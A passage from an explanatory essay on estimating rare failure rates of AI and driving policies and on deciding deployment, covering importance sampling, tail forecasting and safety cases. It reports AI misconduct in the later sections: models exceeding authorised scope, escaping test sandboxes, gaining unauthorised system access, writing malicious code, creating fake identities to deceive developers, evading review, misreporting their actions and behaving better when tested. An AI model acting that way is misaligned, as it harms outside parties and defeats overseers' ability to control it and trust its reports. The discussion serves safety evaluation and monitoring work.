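A system with a clean record therefore has an even chance of failing before it doubles that record. After 300,000 clean trips, the driving agent would have a 99% chance of crashing at least once in the next 30 million. Better prior knowledge would improve this figure, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence such as a good development process could justify claims thousands of times stronger than the test record supports.

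### Making failures common in a simulator

Simulation can reduce the number of episodes needed by making failures more common and then correcting the estimate for that change. Uesato and colleagues did this by choosing difficult starting conditions. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to every step of an episode. In their method, *accelerated policy evaluation*, an adversary controls the random parts of the environment, such as the movements of another car.

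Let $v(s)$ be the probability that the tested policy eventually crashes from state $s$. If the environment would naturally make move $e$ with probability $p(e\mid s)$, leading to state $s'$, the ideal adversary makes that move with probability

$$q^*(e\mid s)=p(e\mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)}$$

This favours moves that bring a crash closer, in exact proportion to how much closer they bring it. Each step then has an importance weight of $p/q^*=v(s)/v(s')$. Multiplying the weights over an episode cancels every term except the first and the last, and since $v$ counts as 1 at a crash, the product is

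$$\frac{v(s_0)}{v(s_1)}\cdot\frac{v(s_1)}{v(s_2)}\cdots=v(s_0)$$

With this adversary, every simulated episode ends in a crash, and its weight equals the true crash rate. On the icy bridge, the adversary would send the agent onto ice on every trip, each crash would have a weight of 0.00001, and a single trip would give the correct crash rate.

The ideal adversary depends on $v$, the quantity the developers want to know. The algorithm therefore learns both together. It starts with a rough estimate of $v$, uses it to guide the adversary, and corrects the estimate after each step.

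Xu and colleagues tested this on a simulated left turn across the path of another car, where the tested policy crashed in 1.7 episodes per million. The zero-failure formula gives about 1.76 million episodes for a rate that low. Their method settled on an estimate after about 1,000 episodes, and its adversary caused a crash in 75% of them. They first had to make the other car's behaviour more variable than normal, because the natural distribution would have produced no crashes to learn from. The estimates were also rough, averaging 2.8 per million over five runs with a standard deviation of 2.9 per million, so a single run could be off by a factor of several.

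### How a search can report a rate that is far too low

One of Xu and colleagues' comparison methods produced crashes even more often than their own method did, yet its estimated crash rate was close to zero in all five runs. Its estimate was also close to zero on an easier version of the turn, where the true crash rate was 6.3% and a few hundred ordinary episodes would have given a better estimate. The researchers suspect that its adversary had concentrated on a few of the ways to crash.

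Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) show this effect in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. They tested a controller that balances a pendulum while random pushes disturb it. The pendulum falls, either to the left or to the right, about once in 51,000 runs. Their algorithm trains a *proposal policy*, which chooses the pushes. The algorithm first counts mild tilts as failures so that there is something to learn from, then gradually raises the threshold until only real falls count.

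With one proposal policy and pushes of any size, the algorithm tended to learn to topple the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were 51% too low on average, and they varied so little over ten trials that they looked precise. With two proposal policies, each specialised in one direction. The weight for a sequence of pushes $\tau$ was then its natural probability divided by its average probability under the two,

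$$w(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{\tfrac12\big(q_1(\tau)+q_2(\tau)\big)}$$

and the estimates were only 4% too low on average. Corso and colleagues took the true rate from 5 million ordinary runs, which contain only about 100 falls, so their reference value is itself uncertain by about 10%. In early experiments, their algorithms failed when the adversary had many variables to control at once.

Such an error is hard to notice. Suppose the driving agent also crashes when there is low sun on a wet road, which happens on another 1 trip in 100,000, so the true crash rate is 2 in 100,000. A sampler that produces ice crashes first might put ice on half of all trips and low sun on a wet road on only 1 in 100 million. In a test of 10,000 trips, about 5,000 end in a crash on ice, each with a weight of 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is 1 in 100,000, half the true rate, with a calculated standard error of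 only 1% of the estimate.

A trip with low sun appears in 1 test out of 10,000. The crash on that trip has a weight of 1,000, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 10. The other tests give half the true rate, with little apparent uncertainty.

If half of all test trips are ordinary ones drawn from the natural distribution, no weight can exceed 2, so the estimate can't jump wildly. But the developers would still need about 200,000 trips on average to encounter the low sun once. Corso and colleagues found no benefit from mixing in ordinary runs, probably because those runs never contained a failure.

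### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures ignores how close the clean episodes came to failing. For language models, developers can often measure this. Asked the same question many times, a model may refuse 9,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values among far more queries:

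1. Draw $m$ queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability $p$ and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate from their ranks what fraction $S(\psi)$ of all queries would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, to those ten points.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n=-(\log n+b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability.

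The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which also gave the tail estimates for training on CVaR. It corresponds to the case where the shape parameter $\xi$ is zero.

For example, suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 query in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. Between these two points, $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On the fitted line, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have shown no failures.

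Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword, which they could calculate from the model's output probabilities without repeated sampling.

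Straight-line forecasts of the riskiest query's elicitation probability were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the straight line produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

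The line did better, relative to the bell curve, at forecasting how many queries would exceed a fixed danger threshold when none in the test had. Its average error was less than one order of magnitude, while the bell curve's was between three and four. Jones and colleagues also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

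$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. With 500,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is above 99%.

Two further experiments were closer to real use. In one, the researchers sampled each query 100 to 500 times and counted any answer with a relevant keyword. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were off by a factor of only about 1.5. In the other, they varied the instructions that set up a model for a particular job and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. These forecasts were also accurate, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

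The forecasts spanned up to three orders of magnitude, whereas popular models answer billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further but lacked the resources to check. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their line depends on only ten scores.

### When the straight line is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on user messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The behaviour was beginning a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 messages to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

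To explain such errors, they split the gap between the forecast and the highest score in deployment into parts:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{highest score}\approx T+C-G$$

- **Noise ($T$).** The fit set, the small sample used for the forecast, gives only a few high scores. The effect is the same for every model apart from its scale, and it usually makes the forecast too high, because the top score tends to be rarer than its rank suggests.
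- **Curvature ($C$).** The true tail may bend away from the line. If scores rise more slowly than the line, the forecast is too high, and if they rise faster, it is too low.
- **Missing kinds of input ($G$).** Deployment may include a rare, high-risk kind of input that the fit set lacks. This always pushes the forecast down.

The icy bridge belongs in the last group. Ordinary trips contain no information about ice, so a better way of extrapolating from them would not help. The tail estimates used for training on CVaR have the same problem.

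Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a collection of inputs into a small fit set and a large simulated deployment. They used the fit set to forecast the deployment's highest scores, then adjusted the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error. Without restrictions, this training can improve the forecast by making the model more dangerous. In one such run, the error fell but the highest chance of the failure rose from 11% to more than 50%. Their main method therefore keeps only the parts of the gradient that would lower a risk score.

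They tested it on a language model that must keep a password secret and on a simulated agent that must avoid traps in a grid. In both tests, they made a dangerous kind of input so rare that it was usually missing from the fit set but present in the deployment set.

| | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs of the rare kind | 0.32% | about 0.15% |
| Inputs in the fit set | 44 | 96 |
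| Inputs in the deployment set | 891 | 1,920 |
| Reduction in squared forecast error, main method | about 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Reduction from training directly for lower risk or higher return | less than 6-fold | 15-fold |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error makes a typical error about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction makes it about four times smaller. In the grid, ordinary training for higher return did as well as the new method. When the researchers also applied a correction learned from the training tasks, the new method did better, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

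Some of the gain came from squeezing all the scores closer together. In a harder version of the password game, the researchers rescaled the scores to remove this effect, and the main method's improvement disappeared. They consider the original gain valid but note that it requires a large change to the model. A version of the method that changed the model far less had a smaller gain, but most of it remained after rescaling. On the toxic messages, where earlier attempts with the main method had ruined the model's replies, this version reduced the squared error 3.2-fold.

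The training works on rare kinds of input that the developers already have. The password game's training data included the rare attacks, and the new inputs that Schwarzer and Niekum tested were all of kinds they had trained on. The driving agent's simulated deployments would have to include icy bridges, and developers who can supply those could also measure the crash rate on them directly. The method is more useful when developers need repeated forecasts from small samples of familiar kinds of task.

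### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a small language model would rank one chosen token as the most likely to come next, given random strings of tokens generated from simple rules. They found the true rates, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by brute force, running the model on about 4.3 billion strings. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no cases.

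Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling. They search for strings that produce the chosen token, then correct for how much the search favors those strings. Two others, which they call *activation extrapolation*, record the model's internal signals on ordinary strings and estimate how often those signals would combine to produce the token, without searching for a string that does so.

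The better of these splits each signal into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different strings, which turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. In the driving example, suppose 1 trip in 100 is icy and 1 in 1,000 crosses a bridge. Among 10,000 trips there is probably no icy bridge, but pairing every trip's weather with every trip's route gives 100 million combinations, and about 1,000 of them include an icy bridge. This assumes that ice and bridges are independent, which is the kind of assumption Butler and Finelli distrusted. Bridges freeze before ordinary roads, so the estimate would be too low.

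Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because importance sampling has to search for inputs that produce the rare output, and sometimes that search cannot work. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a particular output, yet the probability of that output would be easy to calculate. Extrapolation might also offer a new way to train, because lowering an extrapolated estimate would not require finding such inputs. Training to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training on the inputs the search found.

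Part of the ranking depends on how the researchers scored the errors. For a true rate $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, they used

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, one ten times too low gets 6.7, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. The methods being scored often returned zero, so their estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to known true rates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those rates in practice. They propose a scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets users choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

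On the same test data, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining signals gave estimates that were too high. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, recombining signals did better because of its upward bias. For catastrophic failures, an estimate that is somewhat too high may be safer than one that is too low.

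A technique called *splitting* approaches a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can be reached in five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each step, the algorithm keeps the 10% of its samples closest to the event and makes varied copies of them. This works if the measure of closeness guides the samples towards the failure. For the driving agent, measuring how far the car slides might lead from dry roads to wet ones and then to ice, while measuring how hard it brakes might lead to traffic jams instead.

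In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to models whose internals they cannot see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how often a prompt triggers an extremely long reply, with as few as 200 model runs. Their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, drawn so that each string's probability is well defined. They warn that the resulting rates are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

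All these methods vary the input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the query fixed and estimates how often the model answers it harmfully. The researchers make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal signals, sample answers from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model.

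Testing one answer per query missed much of the risk. One model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each once, choosing its most likely words. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query, it answered 74% of the queries harmfully at least once. Harmless-looking rewording also changed the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. For one query, a model's estimated rate rose from 5 in a trillion to about 1 in 700. The lower figure is uncertain because a biased sampler could also produce it, and checking it by ordinary sampling would take too many answers to be practical.

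### Known and unknown failures

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare events occur from exploring what they look like. The methods differ in how much exploring they do.

| Method | What developers must supply | What it can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failures in ordinary use | A way to recognise a failure | Any recognisable failure common enough to occur in the test |
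| Simulation with a learned adversary | The bad outcome, and the conditions the adversary may change | New causes of that outcome |
| Splitting | A score for closeness to failure, and a distribution to sample from | New situations with high scores |
| Importance sampling on a fixed query | The query, and a judge of harmful answers | New harmful answers to that query |
| Forecasting from the highest scores | A risk score, and a representative sample of inputs | No new kinds of failure |
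| Activation extrapolation | The output to look for | No examples, only a probability |

An adversary that searches for crashes by controlling the weather and the route could find an icy bridge even if the developers never thought of one. A forecast from trips without ice could not reveal this danger, and counting crashes in ordinary use would take 100,000 trips on average to reveal it.

None of the faster methods can find a kind of harm that nobody has defined. If the driving agent sometimes blocked an ambulance, a simulator that recorded only crashes would count those trips as safe. Ordinary trips could reveal the problem if somebody checked them for more than crashes.

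## Deciding whether a policy is safe enough to deploy

Whether a policy is safe enough to deploy depends on its failure rate, how often it will be used, how much harm each failure does, and what people would use instead.

### From a failure rate to an expected loss

The number of uses is the policy's *exposure*. A failure probability of one in a million sounds small, but at ten million uses a day it means ten failures a day, or 3,650 a year. Multiplying by the stake gives the expected loss:

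$$\text{expected loss}=N\,q\,L$$

Here $N$ is the exposure, $q$ is the failure probability of one use, and $L$ is the stake. Suppose the driving agent still crashes on every icy bridge, and a taxi company uses it for 500,000 trips a week. It then crashes five times a week on average.

| Per week | Smaller stake | Larger stake |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from ordinary driving | 50 million | 50 million |
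| Expected loss from crashes | 50,000 | 500 million |

The losses from crashes equal a thousandth of the reward at the smaller stake and ten times the reward at the larger one, so the company should not deploy the cars at the larger stake.

Someone who distrusts the points can compare the crash rate with a stated limit or with the existing alternative, though the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. If human drivers crash on 1 trip in 20,000, they would have 25 crashes a week on the same trips, compared with the agent's 5. The agent would then be five times safer than human drivers, but its 260 crashes a year would still be far too many if the city allowed only one.

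A weekly average also doesn't show how failures cluster. Every car runs the same policy, so they all fail in the same weather. If all the ice comes on ten nights a year, the agent has about 26 crashes on each of those nights and none on the others.

After $n$ test episodes without a failure, a cautious developer would set $q$ to its upper bound of about $3/n$, which allows up to $3N/n$ expected failures over $N$ uses. To show that a deployment will bring fewer than one expected failure, developers would need about three times as many test episodes as the deployment has uses, all without a failure. For one year of the taxi service, that is 78 million test trips.

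### Recoverable and irreversible losses

Expected loss treats a hundred small failures the same as one failure a hundred times as large. This is reasonable when people can repair the damage and carry on. For example, a shopping assistant might be used ten million times a day, with each use worth one cent, and fail ten times a day, with each failure leading to a $100 refund. It would bring in $100,000 a day and lose $1,000 to refunds. The assistant is worth using, and its developers can study the failures and correct them.

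Some losses put an end to the activity that was meant to pay for them. For these, the important number is the chance of getting through the whole deployment without a single failure:

$$(1-q)^N\approx e^{-Nq}$$

If the chance of failure per use, $q$, is one in a million and the policy is used ten million times a day, the chance of getting through the first day without a failure is about 1 in 22,000. To keep the chance of any failure over a year below 1 in 1,000, $q$ would have to be below about 1 in 3.65 trillion.

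Many losses fall between these extremes. A death on the road is irreversible, but people accept some risk of it from every kind of driving, so it makes sense to compare a driving policy's death rate with that of human drivers. A comparison with humans is much less helpful for a loss that could outweigh everything the policy will ever achieve.

Developers can sometimes make a loss recoverable without changing the policy. If a coding assistant deletes a user's files once in 100,000 answers, an hourly backup that the assistant cannot reach limits each loss to at most an hour's work, even though deletions are just as likely as before.

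### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had logged more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. But on November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" there.

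Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's count of 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance variation in a count of 185 would move the 82% reduction only between about 79% and 85%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. If the comparisons with human drivers are fair, an average mile in a Waymo car has been much safer than one with a human driver.

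The record provides less evidence about deaths. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few to measure a reduction precisely. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that these constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current cars.

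The ban followed two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so the incidents don't add to the injury-crash count. Even if each of the four cars had caused an injury crash, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 81.6%. The average therefore cannot show whether the cars handle closures safely.

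The incidents show that a known failure continued after Waymo tried to fix it. After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused its freeway rides, made corrections, and brought the rides back gradually from late July. The regulator says the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes. To conclude that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, we would also need to know how many closures the cars had passed correctly and how often people drive into closures.

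California's restriction matches this evidence fairly closely. It applies only to freeways and lasts until Waymo can show that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

### How frontier AI developers argue for safety

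Developers of the most capable AI models have no equivalent of injury crashes per mile for the disasters that worry them most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore divides its argument about *misalignment*, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions, into separate claims. One covers known misalignment, and others cover unknown misalignment, which may be *pervasive* or *context-dependent* (appearing only in certain situations). The icy bridge is a context-dependent failure. One limitation the report lists is that such failures may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

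METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

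In terms of the expected loss formula, the reviewers' agreement relies more on the limited harm the model could do than on a low failure rate. A model incapable of catastrophic harm can misbehave often without causing a catastrophe, but that reasoning no longer holds when a more capable model arrives. The evidence covered known failures and included indirect arguments about unseen ones, but the reviewers did not think it ruled those out. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

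Alignment tests have a further weakness that driving tests lack, because models may notice when they are being tested. METR (2026) warned of this in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. If models behave better during tests, the tests no longer represent ordinary use, and a clean record puts no limit on the failure rate after release.

Stated limits can also be hard to apply, because a limit can guide a decision only if people can tell when a model has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

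OpenAI faced a simpler decision over GPT-6.1 Astra. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that the company cancelled the model's planned October release after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both.

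These were known failures, common enough for an ordinary test to detect. Rejecting a model takes much less evidence than approving one, because a single serious failure can be enough to reject it. If GPT-6.1 had passed both evaluations, the result would have been little evidence about failures that neither one tested for.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, illustrates the difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's isolated test environments failed to contain its models in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation based on that incident. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. An older model did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

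Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher quoted by Transformer, did not find this encouraging and compared it to "whack-a-mole", in which developers remove specific behaviours but leave the underlying drives in place. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own simulation of the summer's incidents, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside its task and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. Similarly, KataGo learned to resist particular cyclic attacks but still lost to variations of them.

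OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as the older model and never tried to get around an automatic review system. The drop in warnings is an average result. Evading review is a known failure, and even if every task had offered an opportunity for it, seeing no attempts would leave a rate of up to 1 in 18,000 plausible. At ten million uses a day, that would be more than 500 attempts a day.

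### What a case for deployment should contain

A *deployment case* is the argument, with its evidence, that a policy is safe enough for a particular use. For the driving agent, a sound one might look like this:

| What the case should contain | Evidence for the driving agent |
|---|---|
| Coverage of named dangers | A list that includes icy bridges, compiled from accident records, near misses and earlier searches |
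| Encounters with each danger in training | 500 icy bridges of different kinds, some of them near the end of training |
| A bounded failure rate | 3,000 test crossings without a crash, all by the exact version for release |
| Adversarial search | A new search against the finished policy, with ice among the conditions it can choose |
| A fallback if the policy fails | A separate system that keeps the car off bridges when the road may be frozen |

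Testing each danger separately reduces the amount of testing enormously. The total failure probability satisfies

$$q\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\,q_i+q_{\text{other}}$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of named danger $i$, $q_i$ is the chance that the policy fails when it meets that danger, and $q_{\text{other}}$ is the chance of a failure from anything else. After 3,000 clean crossings, the crash rate per icy bridge is below about 1 in 1,000. Since 1 trip in 100,000 includes an icy bridge, ice causes a crash on fewer than 1 trip in 100 million. Random trips would give the same assurance only after 300 million of them without a crash. For the taxi service, this limit amounts to about one ice crash every four years.

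The calculation requires that the test bridges resemble real ones and that the developers know how often ice occurs. It also does not limit $q_{\text{other}}$, the risk from unnamed dangers. If the only evidence about those dangers is 300,000 ordinary trips without a crash, they could still cause up to 1 crash in 100,000 trips, or 260 a year. That is a thousand times the limit for the icy bridge, so more bridge tests would hardly strengthen the case that the policy is safe. The developers would do better to look for dangers missing from their list, which is the purpose of the adversarial search.

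A record of how often the policy met a hazard in training helps developers interpret a test with no failures. A policy that passes after encountering 500 icy bridges in training has probably learned to cross them. If it passes after encountering none, the developers should check whether the simulated ice is slippery enough, or whether the policy learned the skill from similar roads.

A fallback helps only if it works when the policy fails. Suppose the fallback relies on a sensor that detects 99% of icy bridges, but the policy crashes only on the 1% where the ice is too clear for the sensor to detect. The fallback then prevents no crashes. Developers therefore need to test the fallback on the policy's failures.

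SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it matters to test each layer of safeguards separately. In SecureBio's tests, the system with all its production safeguards refused every request for help in evading biological screening. But an early version without the separate classifiers rarely refused. The classifiers had been responsible for nearly all the refusals, which a test of the complete system could not have shown. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that, even without the classifiers, refused every request in the test.

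### Staged release and monitoring

Developers can limit the damage from dangers they have missed by starting with little exposure and increasing it as long as no incidents occur. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in only five of its 13 operating areas. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

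Suppose the taxi service makes 1,000 trips in its first week, 10,000 in its second and 100,000 in its third, and stops at the first crash. If the agent crashes once in 100,000 trips on average, there is a 67% chance that a crash will reveal the problem before the full launch. If the company instead launched at full size and took four weeks to react, it would have about 20 crashes. The stages also have to include winter, or they will miss crashes that happen only in winter conditions.

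This works because the company can recover from the first crash. If the first failure is the catastrophe, stopping afterwards is too late, and a small first stage only makes the failure likely to happen later. For irreversible losses, developers can instead expand what the policy is allowed to do in stages, so that they find its mistakes while the stakes are still low. For example, a safety driver can be ready to take over the car, and a coding assistant can run its commands on a copy of the files.

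Monitoring has a similar limitation, because somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can stop it. OpenAI can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). At ten million uses a day, about 4,000 uses would occur in those 35 seconds. If the problem took a day to notice, ten million would occur before anyone gave the instruction.

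Detection can take much longer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It did not discover the fourth, from January 2026, until August.

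Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other incident as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. But the rate was about 1 in 47,000 in the earlier search, which covered evaluations in which Anthropic believed the model might have had internet access. The higher rate is the better guide for anyone planning similar evaluations.

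EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. Wider monitoring gives developers more chances to catch a recoverable failure early, but it protects against an irreversible failure only if it can block the action that would cause it.

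### The cost of waiting

Keeping a policy out of use can also do harm. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, so every 100 million miles that people drive themselves while a regulator waits for more evidence would mean about 310 additional injury crashes. A regulator who demanded proof about very rare failures would be asking for more test miles than the service would drive. Taken literally, that demand would keep a safer car off the road indefinitely, and the cars would never drive enough miles to show how often those failures happen.

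This argument is strong when the losses being compared are of the same kind. An undiscovered fault in Waymo's cars would have to cause more than 310 additional injury crashes per 100 million miles to cancel the benefit. If each crash from the fault did as much harm as 100 ordinary ones, about three such crashes per 100 million miles would be enough.

Reimer sets a higher standard, saying that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. People may well refuse to ride in cars that are only somewhat safer. But if expansion waits until robotaxis meet that standard, people will continue to have crashes that somewhat safer cars would have avoided.

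Regulators can usually restrict part of a deployment without stopping all of it. California stopped Waymo's freeway rides but let the street service continue, which preserved most of the benefit. It is harder to tell whether the freeway ban prevents injuries, because Waymo's 82% figure combines all its roads.

How much users lose when an AI model is delayed depends on what they use in the meantime. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its users still had GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17. They lost a few weeks of whatever improvements GPT-6.1 would have brought.

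The cost can be much higher for a policy with no good substitute. Suppose such a policy would do an amount of good $B$ each year and could cause an irreversible loss $C$. Waiting a year is worthwhile if the work done in that year lowers the chance of the loss by $\Delta$, where

$$\Delta\,C>B$$

If the loss is 10,000 times as large as the benefit of using the policy for a year, delaying deployment by a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of the loss by more than 1 in 10,000. Using the year to train the policy on the danger, or to build a fallback that prevents the loss, might achieve that. Another year of ordinary test trips probably would not lower the risk enough to justify going without the policy.
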